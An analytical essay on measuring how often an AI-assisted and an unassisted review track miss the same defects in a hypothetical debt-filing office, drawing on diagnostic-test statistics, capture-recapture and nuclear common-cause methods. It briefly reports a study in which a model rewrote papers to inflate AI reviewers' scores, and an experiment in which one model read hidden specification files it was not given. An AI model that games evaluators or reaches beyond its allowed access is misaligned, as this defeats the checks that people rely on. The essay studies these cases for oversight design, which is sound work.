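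Medical research has the same gap. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that investigators usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive result. Under this practice, a sick person who is negative on two tests never gets the confirming test.

### Checking only the disagreements

Suppose an adjudicator settles every disagreement correctly and the office confirms every defect that both tracks found. The office will know of 491 of the 500 defects. The assisted track missed 16 of those 491 and the unassisted track missed 41, so the tracks appear to miss 3.3% and 8.4% of defects when they really miss 5% and 10%. The joint miss rate appears to be zero because the office only knows about defects that at least one track caught.

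The records correctly show that the unassisted track missed 25 more defects than the assisted one, because a joint miss adds one to each track's total and so doesn't change the difference. But they make the unassisted track look 2.6 times as likely to miss a defect, when it is only twice as likely.

In discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, researchers compare a new medical test with an older, imperfect one and run a better third test only on the samples where the two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* advises against using the results to estimate accuracy.

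The guidance gives an invented example of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The two tests agree on 211 people, but both are wrong about 7 of those, including 6 who have the condition. The new test misses 7 of the 51 and the older test misses 11. If their misses were independent, we would expect them to miss only one or two of the same people, rather than 6.

If an investigator resolves only the nine disagreements and corrects the older test's results to match, agreement between the tests rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test then appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition, or 98%, but it actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%. Resolving disagreements can turn them into agreements but cannot turn agreements into disagreements, so the agreement rate can rise but not fall. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise it.

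Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, confirm that the correction always raises the estimates. They add that the uncorrected estimates can also be wrong, usually because they count some of the older test's mistakes against the new one, so either set may be closer to the truth.

A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis, but laboratories still use it. In the *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, investigators followed up 62 discrepant results, and agreement on positive results then improved to 95.3%. Samples on which the methods had agreed could not change that figure.

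### Estimating the defects that neither track found

Biologists count animals they cannot see by a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. For two reviewers, the defects that one of them finds act as the marked animals. If one finds n₁ defects, the other n₂, and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total is

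N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the hypothetical office, the assisted track finds 475 defects, the unassisted track finds 450, and both find about 434 of the same defects. The formula gives an estimated total of 492. The tracks find 491 between them, so the estimate implies that both missed only 1 or 2 defects, but they actually missed about 9.

The error comes from assuming that the two tracks find defects independently. The unassisted track found 91% of the defects that the assisted track found, and the formula assumes that it also found 91% of those the assisted track missed, but it found only 63%. The office wanted to know whether the tracks miss the same defects, but the formula assumes that they do so no more often than chance predicts.

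Both tracks found 434 defects, only the assisted track found 41, and only the unassisted track found 16. Every row of this table fits those counts exactly, so no formula can determine the number of shared errors from them alone.

| Defects that both tracks missed | Total defects | Assisted track's miss rate | Unassisted track's miss rate | Joint misses compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
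| 0 | 491 | 3.2% | 8.3% | none |
| 1.5 | 492 | 3.5% | 8.6% | equal |
| 9 | 500 | 5% | 10% | 3.7 times |
| 50 | 541 | 12% | 17% | 4.5 times |

Software engineers have used the method for decades. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspection, where several people read the same document for defects and a manager must decide whether it needs another reading. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so its estimates of remaining faults are too low, as they are in the office.

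Briand, El Emam and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It needs more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four as the minimum number of reviewers for usable estimates. In *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections* (2002), Padberg cites studies that found the existing estimates "far too unreliable".

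*Context Engineering* (2026) applies the formula to work done with AI tools. One tool found none of the defects and a second found 12, so the overlap was zero and the formula would have divided by zero. A standard correction gives an estimate of 12 defects in total, the same number the second tool found. With no overlap, the estimate gives no information about what both tools missed.

An office that can sort filings by difficulty before review can improve the estimate by applying the formula to each type separately. Suppose that among the hard filings the assisted track finds 34 defects, the unassisted track finds 22.5, and both find 15.3. The formula then gives 50, which is the true number. The estimate for ordinary filings is also correct, and together the two estimates recover the 9 defects that both tracks miss. This works because the tracks' misses are independent within each type. The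 estimate for hard filings is still rough, with a standard error of about 5, because both tracks find so few of the same defects.

Sorting does not help if the unassisted reviewers copy. If they copy on 40% of filings, as in the earlier example, the formula's estimate of joint misses falls from 1.5 to 0.5, even though the true number rises to about 16.

### Counting unknowns against observations

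Latent-class models estimate how accurate several tests are when no one knows who is ill. They treat each person's true condition as hidden ("latent") and find the error rates that best explain the pattern of results. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) sets out when this is possible.

Two tests can give four combinations of results, but because the four proportions add up to 100%, they supply only three independent observations. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the share of people who are ill and each test's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Hui and Walter added a second population in which a different share of people are ill. This doubles the observations to six and, if the tests are equally accurate in both populations, adds only one unknown, for a total of six.

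They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium, where they estimated that 3% and 72% of people were infected. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. In sanatorium patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well there.

However, the method depends on the strong assumption that the tests err independently among people who are ill, and likewise among people who are healthy. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests "with unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is stronger than independence among cases of equal difficulty, because some ill people are harder to diagnose than others. Hawkins and colleagues call it highly questionable in most cases.

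Allowing two tracks to be dependent adds two more unknowns, one for shared misses and one for shared false alarms.

| Set-up | Observations | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if one pair may be dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tracks, one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two tracks, two populations | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Three tracks, one population | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Four tracks, one population | 15 | 9 | 11 |

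The results of two tracks therefore cannot show whether their errors are dependent, even with a second population. Suppose the hypothetical office also reviews filings from another region, with a different defect rate but the same mix of ordinary and hard ones. Hui and Walter's method would estimate miss rates of 3.4% and 8.5%, and fewer than 2 joint misses in the original 10,000 filings. These estimates would fit all six observations exactly, so the office would have no sign that they were wrong.

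A third track makes the model solvable in one population but leaves no spare observations to test the independence assumption. A fourth track provides some, and Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) examined whether they are enough in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to miss the same ill people. Three standard checks identified that pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model typically overstated the share of ill people that the dependent tests detected by about 9 percentage points.

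A source that uses different evidence helps more, if the office has good reason to think this makes it independent. Suppose bank records reveal 100 defects, regardless of how hard they are for reviewers to find. If both tracks missed the same two, their joint miss rate is probably around 2%, though chance can greatly affect so small a count. This estimate doesn't assume anything about how the tracks depend on each other, but it would fail if the defects that reviewers find hard were also hard to see in bank records.

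### Auditing filings that both tracks cleared

The direct way to estimate shared errors is to check some concordant cases, those on which both tracks reach the same verdict. The FDA says an unbiased estimate requires applying a better test to at least some of them. Hawkins and colleagues show how to do this with fewer checks. In their invented example, two tests sort 3,000 samples into four groups by result, and a perfect third test checks 200 random samples from each group, 800 in all. From these checks, they estimate that the new test detects 95.6% of positive samples. Without sorting the samples first, the same precision would take 1,450 checks.

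The saving is much smaller when joint misses are rare. In that example, 15% of the samples negative on both tests were actually positive, so 200 checks found 30. In the hypothetical office, about one in 950 of the filings that both tracks cleared is defective. An audit of 1,000 of them finds one defect on average, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none. If it finds exactly one, the true number of joint misses in the batch could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to nearly 50.

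If an audit of 1,000 clearances finds no defects, the office can still say with 95% confidence that the batch contains fewer than about 25 joint misses. A serious breakdown would show up quickly, since a batch with 200 joint misses would put more than 20 in the sample.

An audit finds more defects if it targets hard filings. Suppose one in ten sound filings is also of the hard type. About 890 of the 8,822 double clearances would then be hard, and they would contain nearly all of the joint misses. Auditing all 890 would find about 9 defects, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. The office would still need to audit a random sample of the ordinary clearances, in case its idea of a hard filing is wrong.

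Auditors who read the files as unassisted reviewers do will miss 55% of the hard defects and find fewer than half of the joint misses. Auditors therefore need more time or better evidence than the reviewers had. They should also not know that both tracks cleared the filing, because that could lead them to expect a sound one.

### Planting known defects

An office can also put seeded cases, which have a known right answer, among the real ones without telling reviewers which they are. About 4 of 200 seeded defects would get past both tracks if the seeds had the same mix of ordinary and hard filings as real defects, and about 18 of 100 would if all the seeds were hard. Seeding therefore gives far more data per hour than auditing, and all the measures for cases with known answers apply. The office can also use seeds to correct its count of real defects. If the tracks together catch 98.15% of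 the seeds and 491 real defects, there are probably about 500 real defects in total.

These results hold only if the planted defects resemble the real ones. If the office planted only ordinary defects, the tracks would catch 99.9% of them, and the office would conclude that fewer than one real defect had escaped. Someone who plants defects using the outdated manual from the earlier example will never plant a late filing that the manual allows, so the estimated joint miss rate would be 1.85% when the true rate is 3.8%.

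A set of planted errors can leave out many real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that automated systems in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities planted in software (86%). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities in open-source code, but the contest gave no way to calculate what share of the real vulnerabilities this was.

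Ghanem proposes planting flaws in software to measure whether the AI systems that write it and the AI systems that test it fail together. The flaws must come from a source independent of the system that wrote the software. The same caution applies when an office asks its AI system to write seeded filings, because the system may produce mainly defects it can recognise. Assisted reviewers would then do better on seeded filings than on real ones.

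Errors that both tracks missed and someone later found by accident make good seeds, because nobody had to invent them. Reviewers may recognise an artificial filing by its style and read it more carefully, which would make both tracks seem more accurate than they are.

### Defects that surface later

Some mistakes appear without an audit, when a debtor appeals, a bank complains or a company fails. The FDA accepts clinical follow-up as part of the best available method for establishing who was ill, and the breast-screening study by Kelly and colleagues relied on cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after screening. Where either track can stop a filing, an upheld appeal over a defect that was visible in the file confirms that both tracks missed it.

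These outcomes take time to appear and are incomplete. Screening services invite women back, but nobody routinely reopens default judgments, and a debtor who did not respond to the claim may not appeal either. A debtor can also spot a wrong amount more easily than a gap in the chain of companies that owned the debt, so some defects are more likely to surface than others.

Suppose one in five joint misses leads to a successful appeal. The office would see about 2 joint misses per batch and would not know how many others there were. But its count would still be a minimum, because every case in it is real. Over ten batches, the office would have confirmed about 18 joint misses, while capture-recapture would have estimated only about 15 in total, which would cast doubt on the formula's assumption of independence.

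### What two matching verdicts are worth

When two sources agree, people tend to treat the agreement as two pieces of evidence even if the sources share information. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse how it affects people who receive AI advice. The paper reports no new experiment but cites earlier experimental evidence of correlation neglect, including work by Enke and Zimmermann.

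In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the ill and 1% of the healthy. If one flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

The difference depends almost entirely on whether the doctor and the AI system judge independently. If the doctor always repeats the system's verdict, the second flag adds no information, and the chance that the patient is ill stays at 6.5%. If we extend the example so that the doctor repeats the verdict on just 10% of patients, the chance that a doubly flagged patient is ill falls from 83% to about 32%. If the doctor repeats it on 40%, the chance falls to about 12%. Independent judgments so rarely produce two false alarms for the same patient that even a little copying accounts for most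 double false alarms.

The same reasoning applies to clearances, though the effect is smaller. An official who assumed that the hypothetical office's tracks were independent would expect about one defect in 3,500 double clearances, but the true figure is about one in 950.

Amin and colleagues measure shared information with an overlap coefficient, the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly could never do worse by seeing the advice. Someone who ignores it counts the shared information twice. In their model, this person still gains from the advice if the overlap is below one half, because most of the AI's information is new to them. If the overlap is higher, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently accurate one improves them.

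The model describes one person combining AI advice with their own information, so applying it to an official who reads the verdicts of two tracks is an extension. The official may be worse off than a doctor, who knows what they saw, because the official may not know what either reviewer looked at. An office could help by reporting its measured joint miss rate to anyone who relies on a double clearance.

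### When the tracks agree more often

An office can easily observe how often its tracks agree, but rising agreement can have different causes. The next table compares the original example with two changes that raise agreement by almost the same amount. In the first, both tracks make 40% fewer errors of every kind. In the second, the unassisted reviewers begin to reach the assisted track's verdict on 40% of filings.

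| | Original tracks | Both make 40% fewer errors | Unassisted track copies 40% of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings on which the tracks agree | 92.7% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Joint misses estimated by capture-recapture | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Actual joint misses | 9 | 3 | 16 |
| Defects found by auditing 1,000 double clearances | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Joint misses among 200 seeded defects | 3.7 | 1.3 | 6.2 |

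Agreement and the capture-recapture estimate improve under both explanations, although copying makes the office's protection much worse. The audit moves in the right direction but finds too few defects in one batch to show which explanation is right. The seeded cases separate the two explanations best, and would do so more reliably if the office planted more hard defects.

The office can also test whether unassisted reviewers are cut off from the AI system without knowing the right answers. If they are, their verdicts should not change when the office replaces the system. When a new version arrives, the office can run the old and new versions on the same filings and pick out the types on which they differ, such as contracts with several annexes. If the new version stops more filings of those types and the unassisted track starts to do the same after the switch, its reviewers are probably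 getting the system's output somehow. The test would miss habits that reviewers learned from the old system and kept, and a change in the law around the time of the switch could produce the same shift.

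## What a partly dependent second track is worth, and what raises its worth

In the hypothetical office, the unassisted track stops about 16 of the 25 defective filings that the assisted track clears. A second track that copied every assisted verdict would stop none of them, and an independent track would stop 22.5. The unassisted track therefore provides 70% of an independent track's benefit, despite the errors it shares with the assisted track.

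The unassisted reviewers read 10,000 filings to stop those 16 defects. At the Los Angeles court's four minutes per request, that is about 42 hours of work per defect. If either track can stop a filing, they also hold up about 387 sound filings that the assisted track would have passed, or 25 for every defect they stop. The hours of work and the number of sound filings held up per defect both rise as defects become rarer. With 100 defective filings in the batch instead of 500, the second track would stop about 3 defects and hold up about 400 sound filings.

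Having an adjudicator settle disagreements between the tracks is better for creditors and somewhat worse for debtors. If the adjudicator gets a tenth of them wrong, about 15 defective filings pass instead of 9, but the office wrongly stops only about 80 sound filings, compared with 300 when the assisted track works alone. The office then makes fewer errors of both kinds than the assisted track alone, but this requires adjudicator time.

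### How much credit safety engineers give a second channel

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables two or more components at once. Many of them estimate its probability with the beta-factor method, which Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, describe as one of the oldest. The method divides a component's failure probability, Q, into a part that it shares with the other components, βQ, and a part of its own, (1 − β)Q. A pair of identical components then fails with a probability of about

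P(pair fails) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose each component fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. With a β of 0.1, both fail about once in 10,000, and nearly all of those failures have a shared cause. Adding the second component therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of at most 1/β, or ten in this case.

The method assumes that components fail at equal rates, but the office's tracks fail at different rates. Adjusted for this difference, it would count about 8 of the 9 joint misses as shared errors and the rest as coincidence, giving a β of about 0.31 for the assisted track.

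Engineers seldom see enough joint failures to measure β, so they estimate it by scoring a system's defences. Shorthill and colleagues reproduce a hardware table that scores eight defences, including physical separation, testing, safety culture and component diversity. The worst score on all eight gives a β of 0.3 and the best gives 0.001, so the β for the office's tracks would be just above the table's maximum. The best scores for redundancy and diversity, with the worst for everything else, lower β only to about 0.26. For software, where identical copies share every fault, the researchers raised the upper limit to 0.999 and gave diversity more weight.

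An older scheme estimates β by multiplying 19 scores together, and Shorthill and colleagues point out that one strong defence can then hide 18 weak ones. If 18 defences score 0.99, which is almost no protection, and one scores 0.1, β is 0.083. An office would make a similar mistake if it took a block on chatbots as proof of independence when reviewers on both tracks had trained on the same AI-labelled cases. One question in *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, a checklist for estimating β, is whether diverse channels came from "separate requirements from separate people with no communication between them". Two tracks that share a manual would not meet the condition of separate requirements.

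Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance to staff who review digital control systems, an applicant that relies on a second, different means of protection must document why that means is "unlikely to be subject to the same CCF" (common-cause failure). The second means can be an operator using manual controls, if the operator can act in time. When an applicant relies on diversity within the digital system, the different parts must not share resources, such as power supplies or memory, whose failure could disable the safety function, or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. The plant must also keep checking that each part works. The NRC warns against relying solely on a published method for scoring diversity, because nobody has benchmarked it.

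An office following this approach would assume that the unassisted track misses whatever the assisted track misses until it had evidence otherwise. An extracted date shown on both tracks' screens would count against their independence, much as a shared maintenance tool counts against the independence of backup systems in a reactor.

British assessors also limit the reliability anyone can claim, because some doubt about shared causes always remains. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite a recommended limit of one in 100,000 for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems. An office could set its own floor, for example by always assuming that at least a quarter of the assisted track's misses also get past the second track. It would then report at least 6 joint misses per batch, rather than the 2.5 it would get by multiplying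 the two miss rates.

### Where improvement pays

A small change in the unassisted track can be worth a great deal or almost nothing. The table starts from the office's current miss rates and changes one at a time.

| Change | Assisted track misses | Unassisted track misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | 9.3 |
| Unassisted misses on hard filings fall from 55% to 30% | 25 | 37.5 | 5.3 |
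| Unassisted misses on ordinary filings fall from 5% to 2.5% | 25 | 38.8 | 9.0 |
| Assisted misses on hard filings fall from 32% to 20% | 19 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Assisted misses on ordinary filings fall from 2% to 1% | 20.5 | 50 | 9.0 |

Of the two improvements to the unassisted track, one saves it 12.5 misses on hard filings and the other saves it 11.3 on ordinary filings. The first removes four joint misses and the second about 0.2, although a manager who looked only at the unassisted track's accuracy would think them about equally good. An extra catch by the unassisted track helps only if the assisted track missed the same defect, and the chance of that is 32% for a hard filing and 2% for an ordinary one.

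The same reasoning applies to which filings the second track reads. Suppose the office can recognise hard filings in advance and, as before, one in ten sound filings is also of the hard type. An unassisted track that read only the 1,000 hard filings would stop 7 defects, nearly half the benefit of the full second track for a tenth of the work. Another separate reading of the same filings would stop about 4 more. Reading the other 9,000 filings would stop between 8 and 9 defects, with more than 1,000 readings needed for each. As with an audit of double clearances, the office should still include some ordinary filings at random.

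### Measures that keep errors apart

Assisted reviewers can record a verdict before they see the AI's. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and others in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to make a judgement before seeing its answer. He hypothesises that this also makes the reviewer's errors less like the system's, but has not tested it. Recording a verdict first mainly guards against copying. It would do harm if reviewers defended an early verdict against good advice, because in the hypothetical office those who ignore the AI share 16 misses with the unassisted track instead of 9.

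Giving the two tracks separate source documents protects against mistakes that careful reviewing can't catch. When both tracks followed the manual with the outdated time limit, about 19 defective filings passed. If the unassisted reviewers worked from the statute instead and missed a tenth of the affected filings, about 10 would pass. But the tracks would also disagree about sound filings whenever the manual and the reviewers' own reading of the law differed. The best evidence for separate training cases is Vicente and Matute's experiments with coloured cells, in which people kept making an AI system's mistake after its labels were removed.

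Engineers have relied on different methods for decades. Reactor protection channels, for example, often measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. By 2012, according to Littlewood and Rushby, Airbus's flight-control systems with diverse software had flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. That record shows that diverse systems can be very safe, but not how much the diversity contributed. Ghanem describes an experiment by Nogueira and others with programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

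A different method is worth the trouble only if it changes what reviewers notice in hard filings. Unassisted reviewers might achieve the fall from 55% to 30% in the table by laying a contract's annexes side by side, but probably not by reading the same pages in a different order.

Keeping some reviewers away from AI prevents habits from assisted review from carrying over into their unassisted work, though the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies disagree about how large that problem is. An office that cannot afford separate staff can instead follow Ghanem's recommendation to schedule practice without AI, plant errors, and regularly measure how many of them each reviewer catches unaided. In support, Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and novices stop checking automation that is nearly always right, and that training and instructions do little to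 prevent this. Vigilance recovered when the automation's reliability varied.

An unassisted track may also become more useful as the people who submit filings learn what the AI system rates highly. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite research papers without human supervision, giving it each paper and its AI review. The changes were stylistic, yet they raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. A creditor's lawyers could polish defective filings in the same way, and reviewers who never see the AI's verdict could at least not be swayed by it.

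### Another opinion or an outside reference

Two reviewers who read the same file can agree on something that they cannot check from the file. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, makes this argument about software, where companies now use one AI system to review code written by another. An AI reviewer from a different developer may make different mistakes, but without a statement of what the code is meant to do, it can only compare the code with its own expectations.

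Zietsman planted one bug in each of five short programs and asked AI models to review them without a specification. The models easily found textbook errors but did worse on bugs that were wrong only by an industry's conventions. In the last of three experiments, four models from three families each reviewed five such programs five times. None of them noticed a breach of a medical coding rule in any run. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped values were the correct rule, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time. Automated tests written from the conventions caught every bug.

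The tests had an unfair advantage because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were, and Zietsman describes the results as directional only. The experiment also had no human reviewers. It does show how easily a reference leaks, which matters for any attempt to keep tracks apart. In one early run, Gemini found the specification files on the computer and read them before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat the run in isolation.

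In a review office, an outside reference could be a bank's record of the last payment or a public register of companies. Suppose such records expose half of all defects, regardless of how hard they are for a reader to spot. Adding them to the assisted track alone would leave 12.5 defects, more than the 9 that pass both human tracks. Adding them to both tracks would leave fewer than 5. The records help less if the creditor supplied them, since a wrong date in the filing would then match a wrong date in the record.

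A reference is also useful only if it addresses the right question and somebody acts on the result. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005, on which two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer controlling fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check what matters for safety, such as whether each tank holds enough fuel, because a component can meet its own requirements while the whole system fails. The equivalent in a debt court is to check whether this debtor still owes this sum to this creditor, and to withhold judgment if not.

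### A second channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby also found a case where multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim they contain no mistakes. The secondary system uses fixed wiring and does much less, so an engineer could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

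Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel contains any fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The plant is then unprotected only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is faulty. Whether the simple channel is faulty does not vary from one demand to the next, so it reveals nothing about whether a particular demand is hard. The two events are therefore independent once the assessor fixes the two probabilities, and

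P(both channels fail) ≤ pA × pB

The covariance disappears because it comes from demands that are hard for both channels, and a channel without faults finds no demand hard.

An assessor's doubts about the channels can still be linked, because someone who sees the complex channel fail a test may suspect that both design teams misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C for causes common to both channels, which gives a limit of about C + pA × pB. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for pA and one in 100 for pB, which puts the limit at about 2 in 100,000. If assessors could justify one in 10,000 for both pA and pB, C would make up almost all of the limit. A single fault found in the simple channel also invalidates the claim, and the builders must then replace the whole channel.

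No human track resembles the simple channel. The office's unassisted reviewers miss 10% of defects, so the probability that their track is imperfect is 1. The limit is then the assisted track's miss rate of 5%, and the second track does nothing to lower it. The argument also requires a channel that either has a fault or does not, whereas people have lapses that come and go.

A narrow mechanical check comes closer. Suppose 100 of the 500 defects are claims filed after the time limit, and a short program compares the date of the last payment with that limit. The NRC accepts testing as sufficient for designs so simple that engineers can try every possible combination and sequence of inputs, and comparing two dates is nearly that simple. If the program has a 5% chance of containing a fault and the assisted reviewers miss 5 of the late claims, on average at most 0.25 would get past both the reviewers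 and the program. Most likely none would ever get through, but there is a 5% chance that up to five would get through in every batch until somebody found the fault.

Shared causes soon dominate this calculation too. If software misreads the payment date in 2 of the 100 late filings, and both the program and the reviewers rely on that date, those 2 will pass however good the program is. The check also does not cover the other 400 defects, some of which, such as a gap in the chain of owners, may need a person's judgement.

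### When a second track is the wrong purchase

An unassisted track may be less accurate than a second assisted reviewer, which the office could use instead. In the example, a pair of assisted reviewers misses 9.8 defects and the mixed pair misses 9.3, so the mixed pair's advantage disappears if the unassisted reviewers' miss rates are only 6% higher than assumed (10.6% overall instead of 10%). Assisted reviewers may also be faster, as the law students in Worledge and colleagues' trial were. The stronger reason to keep an unassisted track is that it protects against assisted reviewers starting to copy the AI system, since a second assisted reviewer would then catch nothing the first one missed.

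Extra checks can also make people careless. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear facilities can reduce security. Besides failures with a common cause, he described shirking, when each guard relies on the others, and overcompensation, when an organisation that feels safer takes more risks. An office overcompensates if it uses its second track to justify giving each reviewer less time.

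In the example, if both tracks missed a fifth more of every kind of defect because each relied on the other, about 13 defects would pass instead of 9. Their miss rates would have to rise by nearly two-thirds before the pair did as badly as one careful assisted track. That leaves a fair margin for shirking, but Sagan's argument doesn't include an estimate of how much people shirk. An office could measure this by telling some reviewers, but not others, that theirs is the only check, and comparing the two groups' results on seeded cases.

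The money might also do more good in a single track. Hatton and Sha disagreed over a similar choice, whether to write several programs or one. To match the pair, the assisted track alone would have to cut its misses from 25 to about 9, a 63% reduction. Spending more time per filing would have to reduce both its misses on hard filings and its ordinary misses. If the extra time cut the hard-filing misses to the pair's 8.8 but left the 9 ordinary misses, nearly 18 defects would still pass. A second reviewer catches almost all of those ordinary misses.

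The office could settle this with a trial before paying for either option. One group of assisted reviewers would spend eight minutes on each filing, and the other filings would go to both tracks for four minutes each, with 200 hard and 200 ordinary seeded defects in each arm. The two tracks together should miss about 35 of the 200 hard defects, while assisted reviewers working alone would miss about 64 if the extra time did not help them.
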